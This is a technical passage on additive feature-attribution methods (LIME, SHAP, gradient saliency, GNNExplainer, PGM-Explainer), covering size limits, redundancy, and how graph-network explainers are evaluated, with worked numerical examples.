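| Truncation | Fits all d weights, then keeps the K largest in absolute value | The same match, but only before the cut |
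| Mask selection | Holds the weights fixed and sets K mask entries to 1 | The value of g for that one mask |

LIME's objective uses sparse fitting. Computing Shapley values and reading only the top of the list is truncation. Mask selection finds K features that produce a high output when all the others are removed. Truncation ranks features by the absolute value of their weights, but mask selection takes the sign into account, so a feature with a weight of −3 is near the top of a truncated list but is the last one mask selection would keep.

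Mask selection is easy for an additive g. Each feature adds its weight regardless of the others, so the best mask keeps the K features with the largest weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for a problem in control engineering in *Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control*. They predict a controller's cost from the pieces of recorded data it uses, then keep the K pieces with the lowest weights to minimize the predicted cost. They stress that this choice is optimal for the linear surrogate but can be poor for the real system because of interactions.

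Some explanation methods search directly for a good subset of features and never assign weights. Covert and colleagues list eight such methods. Some Shapley properties, such as symmetry, have counterparts for these methods, but Covert and colleagues find that the counterparts do not determine a unique method.

### When sparse fitting and truncation agree

Sparse fitting and truncation give the same answer if the mask entries are statistically independent under the weighting and each has the same probability p of being 1. Let φ̂i be the least-squares weights without a size limit. With the offset free to adjust, the average squared error of any other weights is

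constant + p(1 − p)·[(φ1 − φ̂1)² + ... + (φd − φ̂d)²].

Setting φi to zero adds p(1 − p)·φ̂i² to the error and leaves the best values of the other weights unchanged. Dropping the features with the smallest absolute weights therefore adds the least error. Li and colleagues prove that for all such masks, as for the eight equally weighted ones, each fitted weight is a difference between two average outputs.

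Weighting every mask equally satisfies the condition. Weighting every mask by LIME's kernel also satisfies it if D² is the number of removed features, because the kernel is then a product with one factor per feature. But the sampling scheme in the LIME paper draws the number of kept features first, so a mask that keeps a given feature probably keeps many others. If every number from 0 to d is equally likely, any two mask entries have a correlation of 1/3.

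Suppose a model's output is exactly −3·z1 + 2·z2 + 2·z3 + 2·z4, and the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally. A fit without a size limit recovers the four weights, and truncating it to K = 1 keeps feature 1. Sparse fitting with K = 1 keeps one of the three weaker features instead. Masks that keep feature 1 also tend to keep the other three, whose positive effects offset most of its negative effect, so a regression on feature 1 alone gives it a weight of only −1. A regression on any one of the other features gives a weight of 2.33 and fits better. That weight is above the true value of 2 because it includes part of the effects of the omitted features.

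### The cost to completeness

An explanation with few features usually cannot add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee's theorem on the Shapley kernel sets the complexity penalty to zero, so it does not apply to a fit with a size limit. In the running example, the Shapley values 4, 1 and 1 add up to the full output of 6. Truncation to K = 1 leaves 4, and K-LASSO with equally weighted masks gives 4.5 at x. Truncation removes the dropped weights from the total, so completeness holds only if they sum to zero.

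We can also force a fit to match the prediction exactly. With an offset of 0 and K = 1, feature 1 must then have a weight of 6, although removing it always lowers the output by 4. The explanation is complete, but the weight of feature 1 includes the contribution from the product of features 2 and 3.

Koriche and colleagues nonetheless require both a size limit and an explanation that exactly equals the model's output at the input x. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and use no offset, so that w·x = f(x). In their illustration, a lender sets an applicant's interest rate at 8 percent. With a limit of two features (K = 2), a low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11. These add up to the rate, but without an offset they also include whatever rate a typical applicant would pay.

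Mixed-integer programming, a general technique for optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices, can solve the fitting problem exactly. Another option is iterative hard thresholding, which repeatedly improves the weights and then projects them onto the set that satisfies both constraints. In the paper's tests, mixed-integer programming certified the best solution within seconds on small and medium datasets but could not do so on the largest, where thresholding still worked. LIME respected the size limit but systematically failed to match f(x). MAPLE, another method based on local linear models, consistently exceeded the limit.

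Both new methods also had lower "relevance error" than LIME. This error, which the framework is designed to minimise, measures how much f varies among inputs that have the same value of w·z as x. LIME sometimes had lower fitting error, because it did not have to match the prediction at x. Koriche and colleagues prove that relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^K times the fitting error, where a larger σ concentrates the samples more tightly around x. For K = 5, the bound is loose when σ = 0, with a factor of 32, but the factor falls to about 1.9 when σ = 2.

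### Redundant features

Even with exact weights, the K features with the largest weights may be a poor set. Suppose the output for a mask is

f = 5·max(z1, z2) + 2·z3.

Features 1 and 2 are redundant with each other because either one alone supplies the full 5. They split the credit for it equally, so the Shapley values are 2.5, 2.5 and 2, and both still rank above feature 3.

| Features kept | Output of f | Sum of Shapley values |
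|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 4.5 |

The top two features produce an output of 5, while features 1 and 3 reproduce the full output of 7. Imposing the size limit during the fit does not help, because with the Shapley kernel, its two exact constraints and K = 2, the best fit still uses features 1 and 2, with weights of 3.5 each.

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses toy examples of this kind to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. In its "taxicab" example, a group's value is the largest individual value among its members. The prize-sharing story in Lundberg and Lee's study has the same structure. The second man adds nothing to a group that already includes the first, but he still receives 2 dollars because the average includes orders in which he joins before the first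 man. This average may be a fair way to divide a prize, but it is a bad way to identify who is needed.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, keep the table of orders but take each feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. They select features for a whole dataset, and their example is a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. Once X3 is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. All three Shapley values are still positive (2/6, 5/6 and 11/6), while the smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1. In the redundancy example, however, the smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 2, so this rule would drop both copies and keep only feature 3, for an output of 2. The criterion finds the smallest sufficient set only under assumptions that make that set unique, but here features 1 and 3 form one such set and features 2 and 3 form another.

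Ranking features is much safer when the model is linear. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, study classifiers that return 1 when a weighted sum of yes-or-no features reaches a threshold. They look for the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, preserves the classification with a given probability while the other features take random values. They prove that adding features in order of score, from highest to lowest, produces such a set. A feature's score is the size of its weight, made positive if the feature's current value helps the classification and negative if it hurts. In one example, the five features have scores of 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Fixing the first and third features, which have the highest scores, preserves the classification with probability 7/8, while the next-best pair achieves only 5/8. For decision trees and neural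 networks, even approximating the smallest set is computationally hard.

### How much a top-K choice can lose

The quality of the surrogate limits the damage. Suppose g is within ε of f on every mask that keeps exactly K features. Let A be the set of K features with the largest weights, and let B be the set of K features with the highest output of f. Then

f(A) ≥ g(A) − ε ≥ g(B) − ε ≥ f(B) − 2ε.

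The middle step holds because no set of K features has a higher value of g than A. The other two steps use the error bound. The chosen set is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. Li and colleagues prove this for their control problem and point out that the argument works for any surrogate, linear or not.

In the redundancy example, equally weighted least squares gives the same weights as the Shapley value, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, with an offset of 1.25. Its error is exactly 1.25 on every mask, so the bound on the loss is 2.5, while the actual loss is 2. With the Shapley value's offset of 0, the largest error on the masks that keep two features is 2.5, so the bound rises to 5. Since the offset doesn't affect the ranking, an analyst can use whichever offset gives the smallest ε.

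The bound is harder to apply to a large model. Verifying ε requires running f on every mask that keeps K features, which is the search that ranking was supposed to avoid. A low average error on sampled masks is not enough, because the error may be large on the mask that matters.

### Choosing features one after another

Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, treated attribution as a search for the subset of features of a given size that maximises a chosen objective, such as the probability of the predicted class. Their method starts with integrated gradients, which averages each partial derivative along a straight line from the baseline to x and multiplies the average by the change in that feature. Greedy PIG then permanently moves the highest-scoring features from their baseline values to their values in x and recomputes the scores for the rest.

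Recalculating the scores solves the redundancy example. Features 1 and 2 tie for first place with 2.5 each. Once feature 1 is selected, feature 2 can no longer raise the maximum and scores 0, so the next choice is feature 3. Axiotis and colleagues add that this is desirable only if the aim is a small set. Someone who wants a score for every feature should give redundant features equal credit.

Axiotis and colleagues tested Greedy PIG on 1,466 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the highest-ranked pixel values and recording the network's probability for its original class. Greedy PIG's average score over all numbers of kept values was 0.85, compared with 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.44 for the best of the other variants. However, the method maximises almost exactly this quantity, and they acknowledge that a selected subset can make a network more confident than the full image does.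 In a pointing test, which is more independent of that objective, they joined four photographs into a grid and checked whether most of the top 15,000 values for a class lay in the correct photograph. Greedy PIG succeeded in 83 percent of cases and integrated gradients in 66 percent, but the test used only 25 grids. When they used the scores to choose 30 features for a new model that predicts clicks on advertisements, the loss was only slightly lower, at 0.4508 instead of 0.4533.

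Greedy selection can also fail. For the output 2·z1 + 2·z2 + 9·z3·z4·z5 and a limit of K = 2 features, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scores the features 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. If the method selects feature 3 first, the scores of features 4 and 5 rise to 4.5, so it selects one of them next. The product needs all three features, so the output is 0, whereas features 1 and 2 would have given 4. Greedy selection has guarantees for some classes of functions, but Axiotis and colleagues leave open which of the necessary assumptions are realistic for neural networks.

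### A size limit inside the Shapley regression

Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, a method by She, builds the size limit into the Shapley-weighted regression. It scores features for a model as a whole, so each subset's value is usually a measure of predictive accuracy. According to She, these values are often not additive because of the scale they are on. The method therefore learns an increasing function T together with the weights, so that T of a subset's value is close to the sum of its members' weights. It updates T and the weights in turn, and each weight update sets all but the K largest weights to zero.

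In simulations with 3 relevant features among 10 to 25, and a limit of 1.5 times the true number, the method found all the relevant features in every run at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, it found 81 percent of them with 10 features and 62 percent with 25. These percentages do not account for the irrelevant features that the limit allows. As noise increased, the weights became inaccurate before the selection did. At moderate noise with 25 features, the similarity between estimated and true weights was 65.5 on a scale where 100 means perfect alignment.

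She also applied the method to prostate cancer data. Ordinary Shapley values ranked seminal vesicle invasion third among eight predictors of tumour volume, with more than 10 percent of the total importance, while the new method gave it almost none. She takes this as a correction, since standard statistical tests also discard the variable. But those tests measure what a variable adds once the others are known, while an ordinary Shapley value averages over cases in which the others are missing. The agreement shows that the new scores are closer to what the tests measure, which is the relevant quantity for selecting variables.

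A transformation of the output cannot remove every kind of redundancy. In the example with the maximum, keeping feature 1, feature 2 or both gives an output of 5. T(5) would have to equal the weight of feature 1, the weight of feature 2 and their sum, which is possible only if both weights are zero.

### Stability near the cut-off

When an explanation is limited to a few features, a small change in a feature's score can add it to the explanation or remove it. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) compares methods by "k-stability", a measure of how reliable a feature ranking is. SHAP generally scored higher than LIME across the paper's datasets, and LIME scored higher than a random baseline.

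*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests how sorting numerical features into bins affects their attribution scores. With three bins of equal width, SHAP's scores shifted by a median of about 5 percent of the total attribution, which reordered features in the middle of the ranking but never at the top. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between two runs of the same explanation. A reader shown only the top three features would have seen the same list, but a longer list that ended in the middle of the ranking could have included different features even where the prediction stayed almost the same.

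## How gradient saliency and GNNExplainer were written in this form

Explanations of graph neural networks usually have a size limit too, because a graph may contain thousands of nodes. Vu and Thai used such a limit in Appendix A of their paper, where they wrote two explanation methods for these networks, gradient saliency and GNNExplainer, as additive methods.

### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, and each node has a list of features, such as the type of atom. A graph neural network computes a list of numbers for each node, called its representation, and updates it layer by layer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, divide each layer into three steps. The network first computes a message along each edge from the representations of the two nodes it joins. The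 network then combines the messages each node receives from its neighbours, for example by adding them. Finally, it merges the result with the node's old representation to produce a new one.

After three layers, a node's representation depends on nodes up to three edges away. The network can use the representations to classify each node, or pool them to classify the whole graph. An explanation can therefore score nodes, edges or single node features.

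### Gradient saliency as a choice of nodes

Vu and Thai explain a prediction f by scoring nodes. The weight of node i is the sum of the partial derivatives of f with respect to that node's features:

φi = ∂f/∂xi1 + ∂f/∂xi2 + ... + ∂f/∂xiF

Here F is the number of features per node. In the explanation model g, the mask entry zi is 1 if the explanation includes node i and 0 otherwise. The appendix then states an optimisation problem:

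maximise R = the sum of φi over all nodes with zi = 1, subject to z1 + ... + zn = K.

The derivatives fix the weights in advance, so only the mask has to be chosen. As with any additive g, sorting the weights gives the best mask. It keeps the K nodes with the largest weights (the paper writes M for this size limit), which are the same nodes that gradient saliency reports as its top K. Vu and Thai say that covering other gradient methods only requires changing the weights.

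A made-up graph with four nodes and two features per node shows how the formula behaves.

| Node | Partial derivatives | Weight φ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and −3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −2 and −1 | −3 | 3 |
| D | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With K = 2, the method selects B and D. Node A has the largest derivatives in the graph, but they cancel, so its weight is zero. If we added the absolute values of the derivatives instead, the method would select A and C. Because the constraint requires exactly K nodes, the method must include C when K = 4, even though C lowers R.

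The appendix never gives a value for the offset φ0. The offset appears in g but not in R, so its value does not affect the selection. For the mask that keeps B and D, g equals φ0 + 1.8, which cannot be compared with any output of the network unless φ0 is known.

The formula also doesn't match the text around it. The formula differentiates the prediction, but the text describes the gradient of the network's loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual loss for a class with probability p is −log p, and its derivative is −1/p times the derivative of p. If f is that probability, using the loss instead of the prediction reverses the sign of every weight and therefore the whole ranking, so node C in the table would move from last place to first.

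### GNNExplainer as a choice of edges

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that preserves a prediction. Ying and colleagues measure the network's uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. They maximise the mutual information between the prediction Y and a subgraph S:

H(Y) − H(Y | S)

The first term is constant for a trained network, so the task is to find the subgraph within a size limit on which the network's output has the lowest entropy.

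The number of subgraphs doubles with each additional edge, so an exhaustive search is impractical. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and runs the network on the weighted graph. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, while penalties push them towards 0 or 1 and keep their total small. GNNExplainer then discards the edges with low weights.

In practice, Ying and colleagues minimize the negative log-probability of the class being explained instead of the entropy. Minimizing entropy rewards certainty about any class. Suppose a two-class network gives the class being explained a probability of 0.95 on one subgraph and 0.01 on another. The entropies are 0.29 and 0.08 bits, so minimizing entropy would select the second subgraph, on which the network predicts the other class.

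Vu and Thai recast the entropy version. They replace the node mask with a table A, in which Aij is 1 if the explanation keeps the edge between nodes i and j:

g(A) = φ0 + the sum of φij·Aij over all pairs of nodes

maximise R = −H(prediction | A), subject to Aij = Aji and a total of at most 2K.

The limit is 2K because each undirected edge fills two entries of the table. The weights φij do not appear in R. According to the appendix, they are "chosen based on the solution", but it gives no rule for choosing them. We could give every selected edge a weight of 1 and every other edge a weight of 0, and g would then just count entries. Weights of 50 would work equally well, because the search for the best subgraph never uses g.

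The recasting also excludes fractional edges, as Vu and Thai acknowledge. GNNExplainer uses them because the search is intractable without them. The additive version therefore describes the problem that GNNExplainer approximates, but not the procedure it uses. One could take the final fractional values as the weights φij, but they would fit the definition of an additive explanation model immediately, without any need for a proof.

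GNNExplainer's objective allows the effect of one edge to depend on others, because it runs the network on a whole subgraph. If the network is confident only when two particular edges are both present, a search with K = 2 can find the pair. Ying and colleagues mention edges that matter only when another path completes a cycle, and say that a linear combination of individual contributions cannot model this. Their method does approximate a random subgraph by including each edge independently of the others, but that assumption concerns which subgraphs are likely, not how edges affect the output.

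*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) gives a more informative link between GNNExplainer and gradients. It shows that the best mask value for an edge is 1 if the predicted class's score increases throughout as the edge's weight rises from 0 to 1, and 0 if the score decreases throughout. In these cases, the best value depends on the sign of the gradient but not its size. The proof covers two-class predictions, treats edges one at a time and leaves out the penalties.

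They tested the idea by comparing GNNExplainer's masks with a rule that keeps every edge with a positive derivative. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was 0.998 for a one-layer network that decides whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, and 0.85 for a four-layer network that predicts the distance to the nearest infected node. On real data, few derivatives changed sign between edge weights of 1 and 0 when the network classified nodes, but almost all did when it classified whole graphs, so the proof's condition often fails for graph classification.

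### The same proof with random scores

Vu and Thai's result for gradient saliency follows from only two premises. Gradient saliency gives each node a real number, and any list of real weights satisfies the definition of an additive explanation model.

The same proof shows that random scoring is an additive feature attribution method. Suppose we replace the derivatives with a random number ri for each node, drawn without running the network. We define g(z) = φ0 + r1·z1 + ... + rn·zn and maximise the sum of ri over the selected nodes, selecting exactly K nodes. Sorting solves this problem for the same reason as before, and every line of the proof still holds. It would also hold if we scored nodes by their position in an alphabetical list.

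The random scores also cannot be identified from the value of R. In the running example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (4, 1, 1), the derivatives are 1, 2 and 2, so the highest R they can give with K = 1 is 2. The arbitrary scores 1, 4 and −2 give an R of 4, and multiplying them by 100 raises it to 400.

LIME's objective does separate these explanations, because its loss compares g's output with f's output on the same altered inputs. With all eight masks counted equally and the best possible offset, the scores 1, 4 and −2 have a mean squared error of 7, the derivatives have an error of 3, and the best linear fit has an error of 0.25.

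Neither recast objective makes this comparison. The saliency objective evaluates g on masks without running f on the corresponding inputs, and the GNNExplainer objective runs f on subgraphs without evaluating g. The appendix therefore shows that the two methods share an output format, with a number for each node or edge and a limit on how many to keep. Unlike random numbers, gradients come from the network, but any claim that they describe its behaviour has to rest on what a derivative measures, or on tests such as randomising a network's parameters to see whether its saliency maps change.

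### The case against linear explanations

Vu and Thai criticise additive methods for assuming that each feature has a separate effect (a "linearly independent assumption"), whereas graph networks combine features non-linearly.

This criticism is partly right, because an additive explanation cannot show that one node matters only when another is present. But neither fitting an additive formula nor calculating a derivative requires the model itself to be additive. The proof in the appendix establishes a limit on what these explanations can express, but experiments are needed to determine whether that limit harms them in practice.

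As an alternative, Vu and Thai propose PGM-Explainer, which explains a prediction with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with the probability of each variable given the variables that point to it. In one example, the Bayesian network estimates a 47.2 percent probability that the graph network assigns a node its predicted role. The estimate rises to 65.8 percent once the state of a neighbouring node is known.

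PGM-Explainer builds the diagram in three steps:

1. It alters randomly chosen nodes by setting their features to the average over all nodes, runs the graph network, and records which nodes it altered and whether the predictions changed significantly. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.
2. It discards the nodes whose records show no statistical dependence on the target prediction, either directly or, in one version, through another node.
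3. It searches for the diagram with the best score. The score rewards diagrams that make the recorded data probable and penalises those with many parameters.

The third step compares the explanation with the network's behaviour on altered inputs, as LIME does. PGM-Explainer therefore differs from gradient saliency both in allowing dependence between nodes and in fitting its explanation to outputs. If it outperforms saliency, either difference could be the reason. A comparison with SHAP is better evidence about additivity, because SHAP also computes its Shapley values from outputs on altered inputs.

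The second step saves time, and Vu and Thai prove that it keeps every variable needed to predict the target, provided that some Bayesian network represents exactly the independences in the data. Strong interactions can violate this condition. Suppose the method independently alters each of two nodes half the time, and the prediction changes only when exactly one of them is altered. The chance of a change is then one half whether or not either given node is altered. Tests on pairs of variables find no dependence, so the method discards both nodes, although together they determine the result. A linear fit that weights all samples equally would also give both nodes a coefficient of zero.

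### How PGM-Explainer was tested

Vu and Thai ran their first tests on six synthetic datasets. In most of them, they attached 60 to 100 copies of a small pattern, such as a five-node "house", to a random graph of 300 or 350 nodes. Two datasets used a tree instead of a random graph. The graph network predicted each node's role in its pattern, and Vu and Thai treated the other nodes in the pattern as the correct explanation. Each explainer returned as many nodes as the pattern contained. For GNNExplainer, the table gives the accuracy Ying and colleagues published, where available, followed by the accuracy Vu and Thai obtained with its default code.

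| Dataset | SHAP | GNNExplainer | PGM-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: houses | 0.947 | 0.925 / 0.729 | 0.965 |
| 2: houses, features based on labels | 0.741 | 0.836 / 0.750 | 0.926 |
| 3: grids | 0.872 | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| 4: cycles on a tree | 0.884 | 0.948 / 0.862 | 0.954 |
| 5: grids on a tree | 0.641 | 0.875 / 0.842 | 0.878 |
| 6: bottles | 0.741 | 0.612 | 0.953 |

Vu and Thai designed the sixth dataset so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role. PGM-Explainer led SHAP by 21 percentage points on it, which fits their argument about interactions. But on the first and third datasets the lead was less than two points, so an additive explanation was nearly as good at finding the pattern. The measure also assumes that the network uses the whole pattern. Vu and Thai observed that on some datasets the network could identify a node's role without seeing every member of the pattern, in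 which case an accurate explanation should omit some members.

The second test used two networks of Bitcoin traders, with 3,783 and 5,881 accounts, who rate one another from −10 to +10. The model classified accounts as trustworthy or not. An account in an explanation counted as wrong if it had not rated the target or had rated it negatively. With three accounts per explanation, PGM-Explainer had a precision of 0.873 on the smaller network, compared with 0.537 for SHAP and 0.375 for GNNExplainer. On the larger network, the figures were 0.833, 0.607 and 0.385. Nobody knew which ratings the model had used, so the criterion reflects a guess about which it should use. An account whose negative rating had influenced the model would still have counted as wrong.

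Gradient saliency appeared only in the third test, in which people rated the explanations. The inputs were handwritten digits converted into graphs, with one node for each superpixel. Ten people saw explanations of 48 correct predictions and rated from 0 to 10 how important the highlighted nodes seemed to the network's prediction. PGM-Explainer highlighted about three nodes on average, and SHAP and gradient saliency always highlighted three. PGM-Explainer received much higher ratings than either. GNNExplainer was left out because the digit classifier could not process fractional edges.

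The raters could judge whether the highlighted parts looked important for recognising a digit, but they could not see what the network relied on. The saliency scores may also have been a weak baseline. Each node's features were its brightness and position, so its score added derivatives with different units. Vu and Thai say that they ranked nodes by the gradient of the loss. If they kept the signs, the method chose the nodes where increasing the features would most reduce the network's confidence in the correct digit. This is the reverse of the ranking in their appendix.

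### Later comparisons of graph explainers

Ying and colleagues considered gradients unsuitable for graphs because derivatives with respect to edges can be very large over tiny intervals. In their synthetic tests, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1 percent more accurate than the alternatives, which included a gradient method. But He, Mishne and colleagues cite later evidence that saliency maps often outperform more sophisticated methods, and that on some datasets explainers struggle to beat a random choice of edges.

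Results also depend on the network being explained. For *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Longa, Azzolin and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight architectures because several earlier comparisons had used only one. According to He, Mishne and colleagues, the results show that some popular architectures are substantially harder to explain than the simple one used to test most explainers.

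In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. They did not include PGM-Explainer. To compute their "pertinence" score, they remove edges, or replace features, in the order an explainer gives and in random orders. The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the model's output more than a random order has. A random ranking should score about 0.5, or less when there are ties, because ties count against the explainer. The averages for node classification are below.

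| Explainer | Pertinence for edges | Pertinence for features |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Input × gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Vu and Thai's construction covers both this method and plain saliency, since only the weights change, yet the two methods score 0.94 and 0.61 on features. Whether a method belongs to the additive class therefore does not predict how well it does on this test. Nerini and colleagues attribute the success of gradient methods to their access to the network's internals. This cannot be the whole reason, because GNNExplainer also computes gradients through the network when it trains its mask.

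Other results offer some support for modelling interactions. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) presents an explainer that accounts for the joint effects of edges, and reports improved fidelity on ten real datasets. Fidelity here combines how much the output changes when the explanation is removed and how well the explanation alone preserves the output. Additive methods remain competitive elsewhere. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) compared explanations with known patterns and selected integrated gradients for two standard architectures.

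All these tests depend on what it means to remove an edge. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting the edge from silencing the message it carries. Suppose a node averages the messages 6, 3 and 0 from three neighbours, which gives 3. Deleting the first edge leaves 3 and 0, which average 1.5. Silencing its message changes the 6 to 0 but still counts it, so the average is 1. In networks that add messages, the two operations give the same result.

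They built one version of integrated gradients for each operation and scored both versions under both operations, on 11 combinations of dataset and architecture where the operations differ. In nine of the 11, each version scored higher under the operation used to build it. An evaluator can therefore change which of two explanations scores higher by changing the removal operation. With GNNExplainer, the same pattern appeared in only four combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings.

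Nerini and colleagues, by contrast, reported stability scores of at least 0.96 out of 1 for GNNExplainer on edges. The two findings are compatible because this score measures the distance between two sets of values, not the agreement between their rankings. If two edges get the values 0.51 and 0.49 in one run and 0.49 and 0.51 in the next, the stability score is 0.98, but an explanation limited to one edge would contain a different edge each time.

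## What a gradient means when it is used as a weight

Any list of numbers satisfies the additive formula, so the case for gradients has to come from what a derivative measures. Simonyan and colleagues treated it as a coefficient in a linear approximation to the network. Near an image x, the class score is approximately

f(u) ≈ f(x) + w1·(u1 − x1) + ... + wd·(ud − xd),

where u is a nearby image and wi is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xi at x. This formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, and its graph is the tangent plane to f at x. A saliency map shows the sizes of the slopes wi and leaves out the constant. Simonyan and colleagues also described the pixels with the largest slopes as those that need to change least to affect the score most.

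They expected these pixels to lie on the object. In a 2013 localisation challenge, they combined saliency maps with colour segmentation to draw boxes around objects. Their error was 46.4 percent, compared with the winner's 29.9 percent, but they had trained their network only on image labels, without object positions. Large slopes therefore often fall on the object, but they show where the score is sensitive, not how much of the score each pixel supplies.

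### Slopes per unit and effects of removal

The tangent plane is a linear function of the raw input, and wi measures the change in output per unit of feature i. An additive explanation model is a linear function of the mask, and φi measures the change in output from keeping feature i at all. To convert one into the other, we apply the tangent plane to the inputs that masks produce. With a baseline b, a mask gives feature i the value bi + zi·(xi − bi). Substituting this for ui gives

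φi = wi·(xi − bi) and φ0 = f(x) − (φ1 + ... + φd).

A mask weight is therefore a slope multiplied by a distance. With a baseline of zero, it is the gradient × input score.

In the running example, f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (4, 1, 1), the slopes are 1, 2 and 2. Multiplying them by the distances from the zero baseline, which are 4, 1 and 1, gives the tangent plane's mask weights of 4, 2 and 2. Its offset is the output minus the sum of these weights, 6 − 8 = −2. The table compares the tangent plane with a model that uses the raw slopes as mask weights and has an offset of 0.

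| Features kept | f | Raw slopes as mask weights | Tangent plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| all | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The raw slopes have a mean squared error of 3. The tangent plane has the same numbers as occlusion with an offset of −2, so its error is 1. The raw slopes rank features 2 and 3 joint first, but keeping only one of them gives an output of 0. The tangent plane ranks feature 1 first, and keeping only that feature gives an output of 4.

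The gradients are valid as slopes, but it is a mistake to use them as weights in a formula about keeping and removing features, as Vu and Thai did with their summed node gradients. The mistake does no harm when every feature is exactly one unit from its baseline, as with a yes-or-no indicator for each word.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. An investor puts x1 = 100,000 dollars into the first and x2 = 1,000 dollars into the second, and the capital after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Another dollar would return more in the second investment, because its slope is 10 rather than 1.05. But most of the final capital came from the first, since the product of slope and amount invested is 105,000 dollars for the first and 10,000 for the second. Ancona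 and colleagues call the slopes local attributions and the products global attributions, although both concern a single input.

Saliency also depends on a feature's units. If feature 1 were recorded in hundredths, its value would be 400 and its slope 0.01, so it would drop far down a saliency ranking, while gradient × input would stay at 4. But gradient × input depends on where the scale puts zero. If a model's output rises by 0.5 per degree, a temperature of 20 °C scores 10, and the same temperature written as 293 kelvin scores 146.5. If the gradient is multiplied by the difference from a baseline of 15 °C, or 288 kelvin, the score is 2.5 on either scale.

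### Gradient × input

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate uses the slope at x for the whole distance to zero. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the score as part of a Taylor expansion around the origin, which would give different numbers. In the running example, the slopes at the origin are 1, 0 and 0, so the scores would be 4, 0 and 0.

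The extrapolation can fail even when features do not interact. For f = x1² + x2² at x = (3, 1), setting each feature to zero lowers the output by 9 and 1 respectively, but gradient × input gives 18 and 2. These estimates are too large because the tangent plane uses only the slope at x, where f is steeper than it is between the origin and x.

The implied baseline of zero also needs checking. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the method to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions settle onto a butterfly-shaped set of states. That set does not include the state with all three variables at zero, so, as the paper points out, the scores explain departures from a state the system never visits. Ancona and colleagues coded the background of handwritten digits as −1 and the strokes as 1, so the zero baseline in their tests was a grey halfway between the two.

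Researchers who study the internals of language models use the same formula and call it attribution patching, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). In attribution patching, the "features" can be activations inside the network instead of inputs.

### Signs and pooling

Using the gradient as a weight involves several choices, the first of which is whether to keep its sign. For f = 3·x1 − 2·x2 at (1, 1), the mask weights are 3 and −2 and sum to the output of 1, while their absolute values sum to 5. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because absolute values hide evidence against a class. Yet in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based methods consistently needed absolute values to do well. A test that measures only how well a method locates important pixels does not reward a correct sign.

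The next choice is how to combine several derivatives into one score, because a pixel has three colour values and a word may have hundreds of embedding entries. Suppose the derivatives for a pixel's colours are 3, −3 and 1. Their sum is 1, the largest magnitude is 3, and the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 4.4. The sum is the rate of change when all three colours brighten equally. The norm is the fastest rate of change that any small change of colour can produce. Papers sometimes misreport the rule. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Simonyan and colleagues had used the norm in their 2013 paper, but that paper uses the largest magnitude.

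On the tangent plane, a pixel's mask weight is the sum of the signed products wi·(xi − bi), because removing the pixel moves all its colour values to the baseline at once. Ancona and colleagues sum in this way for both pixels and words. Summing only the derivatives with respect to a word's embedding is harder to justify, because the axes of an embedding are usually arbitrary, and rotating them changes the sum of the derivatives but not their norm or the sum of the products.

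### Logit, probability or loss

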